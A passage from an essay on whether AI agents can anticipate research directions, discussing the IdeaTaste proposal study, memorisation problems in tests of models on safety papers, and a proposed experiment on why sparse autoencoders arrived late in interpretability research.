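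*IdeaTaste* (2026) does something like this on a large scale. AI agents received a research area's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers the same community published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions people went on to work in, but much weaker at finding the concrete approaches. The history of sparse autoencoders closely fits this pattern. Hundreds of papers tried to interpret transformers between 2018 and 2022, but very few proposed doing it with a sparse dictionary.

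In a review by experts who did not know which proposals came from AI, the agents' proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings. *IdeaTaste* interprets these as weak ideas, not missed opportunities, which is probably right for most of them. But expert ratings and matches with human papers both depend on what the community values at the time. A 2019 proposal for a sparse autoencoder on BERT would have matched almost nothing published in 2020, and reviewers might not have rated it highly either.

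In tests of this kind, it is also hard to show that the model did not learn the answer in training. *IdeaTaste* limits what the agents can look up, but not what they learned in training. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a July 2026 test on recent safety papers, tried to identify the papers that models had memorised. A reader pointed out that it listed a December 2025 paper as memorised by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released in October 2025. Leaked knowledge would make models look more original than they are, so it cannot explain the poor results in *IdeaTaste*, but it would make good results unreliable.

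None of these tests covers sparse autoencoders. One that did could distinguish between the explanations for the delay. It would need a capable model trained only on text from before September 2022, because current models' training data includes the 2023 papers. Nobody has an ordinary reason to build such a model. It would get one of three prompts. The first would describe neurons that respond to unrelated things and ask what to do about them. The second would add the argument that a network stores more features than it has neurons, known as superposition. The third would name dictionary learning and ask for a working version. If the model proposed sparse dictionaries from the first prompt, the idea was within reach of anyone who asked the question. If it needed the second, researchers had mainly lacked the diagnosis. If it needed the third, the link between neural networks and an old technique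 from vision research was harder to see than it looks now.
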